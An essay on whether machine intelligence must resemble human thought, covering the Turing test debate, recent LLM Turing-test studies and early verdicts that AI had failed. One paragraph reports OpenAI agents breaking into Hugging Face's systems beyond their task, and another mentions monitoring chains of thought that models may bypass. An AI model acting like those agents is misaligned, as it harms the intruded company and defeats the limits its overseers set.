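# Whether AI thought must resemble human thought, and why early AI was judged a failure

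## Four ways a machine's thought could differ from a human's

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people use intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, playing chess or holding a conversation. For decades, people have asked two questions about the field. The first is whether a machine could think in a way so unlike human thinking that people would not recognise it as thinking. The second is why critics said for so long that AI research had failed, supposedly because its programs did not produce human-like results.

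Both questions involve the choice of a test for intelligence. Anyone who tests for resemblance to human thought will conclude that a machine that thinks differently does not think at all, and may then judge a successful program a failure. The historical record is needed to establish whether this happened, since some famous verdicts against early AI were based on cost, unmet promises or the narrowness of the programs.

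"Thought" also needs a working definition. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This definition does not mention brains or language, so it leaves open whether thought must be human. It also does not require consciousness, so a reader who holds that real thinking requires experience will want to add that condition.

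### Four senses of "alien"

Writers who call AI alien mean different things. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" because it works through non-human cognitive mechanisms. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, is more concerned with abilities that differ from human ones, and with the risk that machines will not hold to human principles. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether AI systems use concepts that people lack. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

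The easiest difference to observe is an unfamiliar pattern of abilities and errors. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. It also reports that the top model on a test of reading analog clocks was right about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The two scores may belong to different models, so they describe the state of the art more than any single system. In an earlier round of clock-reading, with models from 2025, the median error was three minutes for people and one hour for the best model, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness, according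 to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. Newer systems are still uneven, though in different places. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other systems on 55 benchmarks, found strong results on tasks that involve interpreting an image or reasoning about it, and larger gaps on tasks that require exact geometry.

A machine can give the same answers as a human while using a different method. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a change, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, will switch to an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations changed real features of the data, which classifiers respond to consistently but human eyes do not pick up, whereas critics took the mislabeling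 as proof that classifiers had learned nothing about the objects. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the same program may use some of those features when it correctly labels an unaltered picture.

People already differ in their concepts, the ways they group things together. Russian speakers must use different words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". Pierucci and colleagues imagine a much larger difference. Suppose that a pattern of activity inside an AI system appears whenever the input contains a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule, or a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person would say that all of these upset an expectation, but the system's grouping might be more exact and match no human word or idea. In this hypothetical case, the concept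 would have to be more than new to us, since someone who has never heard of mermaids can understand the idea at once by combining a woman with a fish.

A recent example of different goals comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki observes that the agents kept to one boundary, since they did not try to manipulate people into letting them in. But they took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A person who refused on principle to trick the staff would probably have refused to break in as well. This could be an alien goal or a familiar rule that carried over to a new situation in an unfamiliar way, and the incident alone does not show which.

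A system can be alien in one of these senses and ordinary in another. The Hugging Face agents did something that human hackers do, and an investigator can describe it without new concepts. The image classifier may use features that nobody sees, but it sorts pictures under labels that people chose. Humans can also have an unusual profile of abilities. Some people can name the weekday of any date across several centuries but find everyday tasks hard, and nobody concludes that their goals or concepts must be inhuman.

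### Acting like a person and thinking like one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel divide these differences another way. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us in tasks that take intelligence, producing the answers, errors or conversation that a person would. It is inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying cognitive mechanisms. A jagged profile of abilities is an outward difference, while a different method or stock of concepts is an inward one that may or may not show in behaviour.

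Both kinds of likeness come in degrees and depend on who is comparing. Dogs are more familiar to people than octopuses are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that to someone from a rich industrial society, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence will seem less familiar than a neighbour's, which is no reason to rank it lower.

A small sum shows how far outward and inward likeness can separate. Here are three ways to multiply 17 by 24.

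- By long multiplication, 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 20 = 340, and the two add up to 408.
- By a shortcut, 17 is 20 − 3 and 24 is 20 + 4. Their product is 20² + 80 − 60 − 12, which comes to 20² + 8, or 408.
- By logarithms, one adds instead of multiplying. The logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that yields it: about 1.2304 for 17 and 1.3802 for 24. The sum is 2.6106, and 10 to that power is about 407.94, which rounds to 408.

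A judge who sees only "408" cannot tell which method produced it. Mistakes are more informative. Someone who forgets to carry the 2 in 17 × 4 writes 48 and ends with 388. Someone who takes the shortcut and forgets to subtract the 12 gets 420. Someone who uses logarithms to only three decimal places gets about 407.4, and so will answer 407 even without making a slip.

All three methods are human ones, and people used tables of logarithms for centuries, so a different method is not necessarily an inhuman one. Whether a machine and a person follow the same steps also depends on how finely the steps are described. A computer can multiply by adding up partial products, as a pupil does, but with binary digits instead of decimal ones. The procedures are the same in outline but differ in detail, and at the level of transistors and brain cells they have almost nothing in common. A claim that a machine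 does or does not think like a person is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of comparison.

### How AI systems reach an answer

Symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, uses programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules that programmers write down. A symbolic program for multiplying 17 by 24 might contain the schoolbook procedure line by line, so anyone who can read the code can compare its steps with a pupil's.

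A neural network is a system of many adjustable numerical connections, with no such list of steps. Engineers feed it examples and measure how far its output is from the desired one, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers until the errors shrink. Nobody chooses the method that results. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and finding out how a trained network does its sums requires separate research.

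A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually with further training in answering questions and carrying out tasks. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, uses a sliding puzzle to show why prediction can amount to more than it seems. The player has to put fifteen numbered tiles in order. Bhatia invents a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" begins with 16 symbols that describe the scrambled board, then lists the tiles in the order they move, and ends with the full stop when the puzzle is solved. A network that learns to continue these sentences correctly is choosing moves, although it was trained only to guess the next symbol.

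Many recent LLMs also write out intermediate text before answering, called a chain of thought. For 17 × 24, the chain might add 68 and 340 to get 408, as a pupil would on paper. According to Pachocki, much of these models' capability comes from this written reasoning, and OpenAI monitors it for signs of unwanted aims. But he adds that models are becoming much more capable without writing anything out. A human-looking chain of thought is therefore some evidence of human-like steps, but not a full record of what happens inside the network.

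### Competence and performance

A system's errors are hard to interpret until it is clear whether the test gave it a fair chance. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular test conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky popularised this distinction for language in the 1960s, but it also applies to arithmetic. Asked for 17 × 24, a pupil who multiplies perfectly but misreads 24 as 29 will answer 493. A pupil who cannot multiply may still give the correct answer, 408, after memorising it from the answer key.

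With machines, the gap between ability and performance can be extreme. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a self-driving car at a chess tournament and a server running a language model in the desert with no power supply. Failure in those settings is little evidence of what either system can do in a suitable one. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a more everyday case from Karpathy. He says that people who have tried only a free chatbot or its voice mode see silly mistakes, while people who use the strongest models for professional programming see them restructure entire codebases. Some of that contrast is between weaker and stronger models. The rest may come from the surrounding software, which can give the same model better tools and more time.

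A defender can abuse the distinction by blaming any failure on the conditions. The excuse is more credible when the defender names the obstacle, removes it, and the system then succeeds.

### Not yet recognised, or impossible to recognise

An unfair test could lead people to overlook a machine's thinking, and a better test would correct the mistake. People can easily confuse thought that nobody has yet recognised with thought that nobody could ever recognise. Bhatia's puzzle sentences illustrate the first, milder possibility. A friend who came across them without explanation would take them for meaningless strings of numbers, but they contain everything needed to replay the solution.

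Partial recognition is also possible. Sperm whale calls have an elaborate structure of rhythm and tempo, and biologists can describe much of it without knowing what most of it is for. Pierucci and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction for AI between identifying a pattern inside a model and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a pattern when they can locate it repeatedly, alter it, and measure a reliable effect on what the model does next. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it stands for. Researchers could identify a pattern and go years without being able to interpret it, and it would be strange to call the pattern undetectable during that time.

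Past failures to recognise some kind of thought cannot show that recognising it is impossible, because that would be a claim about every future instrument, experiment and concept. Nor is the difficulty of detection a reason to believe in hidden minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of attributing human qualities to AI, grants that a system without a human-like mind might still have a quite different kind. It then asks how anyone could find out, since the usual comparisons with human behaviour may be unreliable in such a case, and advises against attributing a human-like mind or any other kind to current systems without adequate evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are far more open to the idea of strange intelligence, also don't claim that it is impossible to recognise. They write that the stranger an intelligence is, the easier it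 is for people to miss what it is doing.

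## The Turing test and thinking that is unlike a human's

The best-known test of machine intelligence measures how human a machine appears. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He saw at once that a machine might think in its own way and fail the test because of it.

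### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to be found by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

Three people play: a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man. They communicate by teleprinter so that voices and looks don't give anyone away. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she was the woman wouldn't help, because the man could type the same thing.

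A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often in this version as in the game between a man and a woman. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in four games out of ten, a machine that deceives them equally often would match him. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in treating this comparison as the rule for scoring the test. Many other experimenters have used a simpler standard of 50%, the score of an interrogator who guesses.

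Turing was vague about whom the machine should imitate. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Hayes and Ford read him literally, as saying that the machine has to pass for a woman, just as the man it replaces had to. But Turing later has a man play the other contestant, and most readers have assumed that the machine only has to pass for a human being.

The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34957 to 70764. The respondent takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. If Turing intended the error, he was showing a machine that imitates human weakness at arithmetic.

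Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Some organisers of later contests took these figures as the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misreading, noting that Turing told BBC listeners in 1952 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass. He could hardly have said so if he thought that meeting his fifty-year forecast counted as passing.

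### The objection from different thinking

Turing noticed that the imitation game is weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would infer that he can't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so fail at the imitation. Turing called this objection very strong. He replied only that if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, the objection need not trouble us.

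This reply covers only machines that pass, because it relies on the claim that any machine that passes thinks. That claim makes passing a *sufficient* condition for thinking. The objection concerns whether passing is also a *necessary* condition, meaning that any machine that thinks will pass. Passing can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, anyone who runs a marathon in under three hours is fit, but so is a champion swimmer who has never run one. In the same way, a pass would be good evidence that a machine thinks, but a fail would leave the question open.

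Turing also wrote that his criterion would be unsatisfactory if digital computers turned out to be unable to do well in the game. In that case, he would have blamed the criterion before concluding that computers cannot think. This fits the reading that failing the test proves nothing, though he did not say so explicitly.

Many later readers overlooked the asymmetry, some by making the test part of the definition of AI. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg, who defined AI as the enterprise of building a symbol system that "can reliably pass the Turing Test". This definition makes passing the test necessary as well as sufficient, so a program that does brilliant work but cannot chat has not achieved the field's aim. Hayes and Ford also quote Frederick Allen, who treated failure at conversation as failure at AI. In *The Atlantic* in 1994, he called traditional AI "a backwater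 at best" and complained that nobody had ever designed a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject.

Turing is partly responsible for this. He offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, so readers naturally take a "no" to the new question as a "no" to the old one.

### French's seagulls and the case against necessity

The cognitive scientist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but give up, because a thrown pebble also moves through the air, a balloon also stays up and a penguin also has wings. They agree instead on a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. If they can never tell which is which, they will certify that the machine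 flies. They assure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing".

Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles and hummingbirds would all fail the philosophers' test, and possibly so would seagulls from other islands. Whatever passes does fly, so the philosophers have made no logical mistake. But they have learned almost nothing about flight in general, because they can certify only copies of the one flyer they already knew. French thought the Turing test had the same defect. He accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

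His argument depends on what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. In one kind of experiment, people decide whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could measure these reaction times in a group of volunteers the day before, give both contestants the same task, and guess that the human is the one whose times are closer to the volunteers' average.

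French also offered more ordinary-looking questions, because someone might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. One is how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Another is how good "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear. Most English speakers will find the first awful and the second rather sweet, because "Flugblogs" reminds them of "blob" and "bog", and "Flugly" of "snugly" and "cuddly". Such questions can also use everyday words. Anyone who remembers playing in autumn might rate dry leaves a 4 as hiding places, although no dictionary mentions this use under "leaf".

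Banning such questions would not help, since no clear line separates them from other questions. Turing's own request for a sonnet draws on the same associations. French concluded that any attempt to repair the test to measure intelligence in general was bound to fail, because the physical, subcognitive and cognitive levels of human thought are too interwoven to separate.

French made two claims here, and the first is stronger. It is that an intelligent being who had lived a different kind of life would be detectable in the test. This is hard to deny and does not depend on anything about computers. French had to assume that the interrogator and both contestants came from the same culture, since otherwise a perfectly intelligent foreigner could lose. This is enough to show that passing the test is not necessary for intelligence. The second claim is that, in practice, a computer could acquire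 human associations only by living a human sort of life. That was a prediction about engineering, and later experiments bear on it.

### Block's lookup machine and the case against sufficiency

French attacked the test for being too hard, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine with no intelligence could pass it. He imagined a test of fixed length, say an hour. The number of different conversations that two people can type in that time is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists them all and stores in the machine every one in which the second party's lines make sense. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so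 on until time runs out.

Every reply would be sensible, but the machine would produce each one just by looking it up. Block held that the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. If he is right, an intelligent system and an unintelligent one can show the same outward behaviour, and the difference lies in how they produce it. Block objected specifically to the machine's use of lookup, and he allowed that beings that process information quite differently from people could still be intelligent.

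An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn and takes eleven turns, which is perhaps a quarter of an hour of chat. The machine needs 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, replies for the last turn alone. If a billion people each wrote one reply a second, they would need about 30 million billion years, roughly two million times the age of the universe. A machine of any feasible size has to use what different questions have in common to construct answers it has never stored, which is much closer to what people mean by intelligence.

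How far this answers Block depends on what passing the test is meant to establish. If passing is meant to define thinking, his machine is a sound objection even though nobody can build it, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. The objection is weak if passing is only meant to be evidence of thinking, since if nothing in the real world could pass by lookup, a real machine that passes is doing something else. Copeland defended Turing along these lines in *The Turing Test* (2000), arguing that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world and never claimed that it held in all conceivable ones. Turing's wording does give Block some support, because Turing asks about "imaginable" computers and allows them whatever storage they need. But his forecast was about machines that could store about 10⁹ binary digits, far too few to hold Block's list.

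### Did the test mislead AI research?

By the 1990s, some researchers thought the Turing test had damaged the field. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, a chapter based on a 1990 talk, Whitby (1997) divided the test's influence into stages. In his account, it inspired everyone concerned with AI from 1950 to 1966, distracted researchers from more promising work from 1966 to 1973, and then distracted mainly philosophers until 1990. His entry for 1990 is "Consigned to history".

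Whitby admits the dates are somewhat arbitrary. He took them from the first publications about two chatbots, ELIZA (1966) and PARRY (1972), and from the conference where he gave the talk. ELIZA, which worked by simple written rules, persuaded some users that it understood them. In Whitby's view, it was research into creating illusions in people and had little to do with intelligence. He thought the wish to imitate humans had produced such curiosities when the field needed useful tools, and had given researchers an excuse to avoid the harder job of working out an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines. He rejected even the weak claim that a truly intelligent machine would have to be able to pass the Turing test.

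Hayes and Ford also objected to the test's experimental design. Psychology students learn never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. In the imitation game, a machine passes when the judge finds no difference, so the result depends on how clever the judge is. The game also gives no measure of partial progress, and it rewards trickery. One winner of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots that began in 1991, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and backspaced to correct it at human speed. In the same contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs.

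Hayes and Ford thought the Turing test did the most harm by distorting how AI researchers saw their own successes. A program that beats people at a specialised task does so partly by being unlike them, so anyone who uses Turing's standard can't count it as a success. Like Whitby, they compared AI with aviation, where engineers succeeded after they stopped copying birds.

The evidence for this is thin in places. Whitby gives no count of projects or budgets that researchers diverted to the imitation game. He concedes that few researchers would openly have called building a machine to win it useful work, so he places its influence at a "subconscious or subcultural level", where it is hard to check. French (2012), who also wanted to retire the test, recalled that serious AI researchers had given up hope of passing it and turned to other work. Hayes and Ford's textbook and magazine article are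 more concrete, but they support a narrower claim, that the test distorted how people described the field and judged it from outside.

Defenders of Turing reply that he never asked for any of this. In *The Turing Test*, Copeland points out that Turing did not define thinking, and declined to do so when the subject came up in the 1952 radio discussion. The passage about different thinking is further evidence, since Turing could not have granted that a thinking machine might lose the game if he had defined thinking as success in it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot goes further in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020). She relies on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" that depends partly on the observer's state of mind. On her reading, to call something intelligent is to say something about how people respond to it under suitable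 conditions, which the game supplies. The judge cannot see the machine and has to compare it directly with a person, so a machine that is merely charming is less likely to win the judge over.

*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment (2024)* offers another defence of Turing. It argues that he devised the game as a thought experiment to answer his critics, and chose conversation partly as a concession to them. But it also credits him with giving John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other founders of AI their basic definition of the problem. So Turing may have meant something modest, and the field may still have taken a demanding goal from him. Even if Copeland and Proudfoot are right that Turing did not make the mistake, others may have made it.

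### Language models play the game

For decades, the argument over the Turing test went on without a machine that could do well at it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first strong results in the three-party form. Jones and Bergen released the main experiment in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human contestant, called the witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

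Jones and Bergen tested two LLMs, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. They gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, they told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background about the game and recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

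Because critics had complained about the time limit, Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 new Prolific volunteers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Instructions | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
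|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | Written rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | not tested |

These figures partly answer the complaint about experiments that detect nothing. Interrogators could spot ELIZA, so they were not guessing throughout, and GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above 50%, which is a positive finding. Block's machine, which stores every possible chat, can't explain the results either, because LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store them all.

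Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a further test in Finland. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. They asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but in 23 rounds where they said so, they were right only twice. Hayes and Ford's complaint does apply here, because Segersven and Henttonen counted the absence of a significant difference as a pass. With so few judges, the result is compatible with judges having a true success rate of about two in three.

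Temtsin and colleagues, including Proudfoot, reached the opposite conclusion in a study revised in August 2026. They set no time limit and ran 37 games with the machine and 37 of Turing's original game between a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 games but the man in only 16, so the machine failed badly by Copeland's rule.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, which was instructed to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain other people's positive results. This seems doubtful because their own machine games lasted about fourteen minutes on average, close to Jones and Bergen's fifteen, and they found no effect of duration on accuracy. The older model and different instructions are more likely causes. Still, Jones and Bergen ran no game between men and women, so nobody can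 score their models by Turing's own comparison.

### What critics made of a pass

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures human-likeness directly and intelligence only indirectly, and they do not claim to have found thinking machines. Few of their interrogators set the kind of problems Turing had imagined. Knowledge and reasoning came up in only 12% of games, while small talk came up in 61%. A sign that a witness lacked knowledge was among the more reliable reasons for calling them human. GPT-4.5 could beat real people because interrogators compared both witnesses with their own idea of a person, and the model fitted that idea better.

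The scores also support Turing's asymmetry, because they show that failing the test proves very little about intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when it was told to use slang and 36% when it wasn't, but it was the same trained network in both conditions and no less intelligent in the second. GPT-4o can write working programs and is far more capable than ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, yet it scored no better.

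French's prediction has held up less well. In 1990 he thought that experience of the world was virtually the only way to acquire human associations. In 2012 he was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, though he allowed that huge stores of recorded human life might enable a computer to answer questions about people's feelings and reactions. That is roughly what happened. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about such things as love and weather. These games did not use French's stricter procedure, in which the interrogator polls a group of people beforehand and compares averages, and a machine might still fail under it. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the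 facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Temtsin and colleagues cite 2025 articles in *Nature* and *Communications of the ACM* as calls to abandon the Turing test. A cynic could attribute these calls to the AI effect, the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. That criticism is fair for anyone who praised the test until a machine passed, but not for French, Whitby, or Hayes and Ford, who wanted to retire the test when every machine was still failing it.

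Segersven and Henttonen would keep the Turing test for a different purpose, which is to find out whether an outsider can pass as a member of a particular community. Sociologists had already used imitation games between groups of people in this way. Segersven and Henttonen add that critics such as Block underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. Temtsin and colleagues expect the test to remain central to judging machine intelligence, provided that experimenters follow Turing's instructions.

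## Why early AI was judged to have failed

In *The Myth of AI Failure*, Whitby (2003) argued that AI had been a remarkable success. He thought one of the main reasons people called it a failure was that they mistakenly believed its goal was to replicate human intelligence, which it had not done. He had made a similar complaint about the Turing test a few years earlier, when he called it a blind alley.

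Whitby wanted AI to study intelligence in general and to build useful machines, as he also argued in his attack on the Turing test. He saw little point in manufacturing more human intelligence when the world already had about six billion people.

Whitby blames two groups for the myth that AI failed. One is philosophers who think AI is misguided altogether. His example is Hubert Dreyfus, who gave a 1998 lecture called *Why Symbolic AI Failed*. According to Whitby, Dreyfus began by claiming that Turing had predicted machines indistinguishable from humans and that symbolic AI had adopted this as its goal. Whitby thinks both claims are false, and that anyone who accepts them will find it easy to argue that AI failed.

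The other group consists of AI researchers who promote their own approach by disparaging everyone else's. Whitby's example is Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a 1991 paper, Brooks wrote that AI had set out to replicate human-level intelligence, which he thought too complex and too little understood to divide into manageable parts. He proposed building simple robots that could cope on their own and improving them step by step. Whitby concedes that Brooks never said that earlier approaches had failed. But *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, quotes Brooks as saying more bluntly that nobody talked any more about "replicating the full gamut of human intelligence" and that researchers had retreated into specialised problems.

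These examples are late, since the best-known verdicts against AI date from 1965 to 1973. Whitby doesn't discuss the two official ones, from 1966 and 1973. He mentions only briefly that AI researchers had made wildly optimistic predictions, although he admits that these contributed to the myth. His explanation therefore needs checking against the earlier record.

### Simulating people and solving problems

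Some of the founders of AI set out to reproduce human thinking. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Clifford Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon offered as a theory of how people solve problems. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that usually reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot yet carry out the operation, it makes removing the obstacle a new goal.

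Logic puzzles suited the method well. For example, the program might have to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only rules that preserve the meaning.

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. One rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places, which gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The bracket contains "if … then" where the target has "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
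3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The two sides of an "or" can also change places, which gives "(Q or P) and R".

At each step the remaining difference determines which rule to try, so the program does not have to try them all.

Newell and Simon gave logic problems to students, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts with a record of the steps taken by their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They found a good deal of agreement and some mismatches. In this work they were testing whether GPS reasoned the way people do, so a critic who objected that it did not think like a person was applying their own standard.

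John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a different aim. McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, described the field's main scientific activity as the study of information and problem solving "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans". He thought the method depends more on the problem than on who or what is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is a person or a computer. A program might therefore resemble a person even if nobody tried to copy one.

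In Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), a British review of AI with replies from researchers, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland distinguished simulating human thought from studying intelligence in general. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A researcher simulating human thought has to build that limit and the errors it causes into the program, while one studying intelligence in general can leave it out. Sutherland said Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, was studying intelligence in general.

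Under this second aim, researchers could use any method that worked, human or not, but McCarthy still wanted to know why it worked. He complained that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper without explaining how the program does it.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes early AI as both a conceptual attempt to uncover and duplicate the processes behind human cognition and a practical attempt to program tasks that people could do and computers could not. Whitby is right that replicating human thought was not the whole field's goal, but it was a goal of two of the field's most prominent researchers.

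### The early promises

Outside the laboratories, the founders' predictions attracted more attention than their differences over method. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the original texts of many of these predictions. In 1957 Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and another would compose music that critics took seriously.

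Simon's most famous prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, as the magazine Prospect did in 2023, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

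This defence is weak because comparative advantage determines who does which job most profitably, and people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Simon's passage is therefore consistent with machines that can do any human job. Haigh quotes an even broader claim from 1960, in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

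Minsky made similar forecasts. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he probably didn't say this. He denied it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

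Many researchers were more cautious. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 42% of whom thought adult human-level intelligence in computers was more than fifty years away. But cautious researchers seldom published forecasts, so the forecasts that people quote come from the optimists.

All these promises concern what machines would be able to do. A machine that could do any work a man can do would have fulfilled Simon's promise, even if it used methods no man has ever used. No such machine existed by the 1980 deadline. A critic could fairly call that a failure without assuming that AI was meant to copy the human mind.

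### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus began criticising AI long before the lecture that Whitby attacked. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's work there. He concluded that they had shown computers could solve specific problems but had offered no insight into intelligence itself.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that programs left out three human ways of handling information, which he called fringe consciousness, essence/accident discrimination and ambiguity tolerance.

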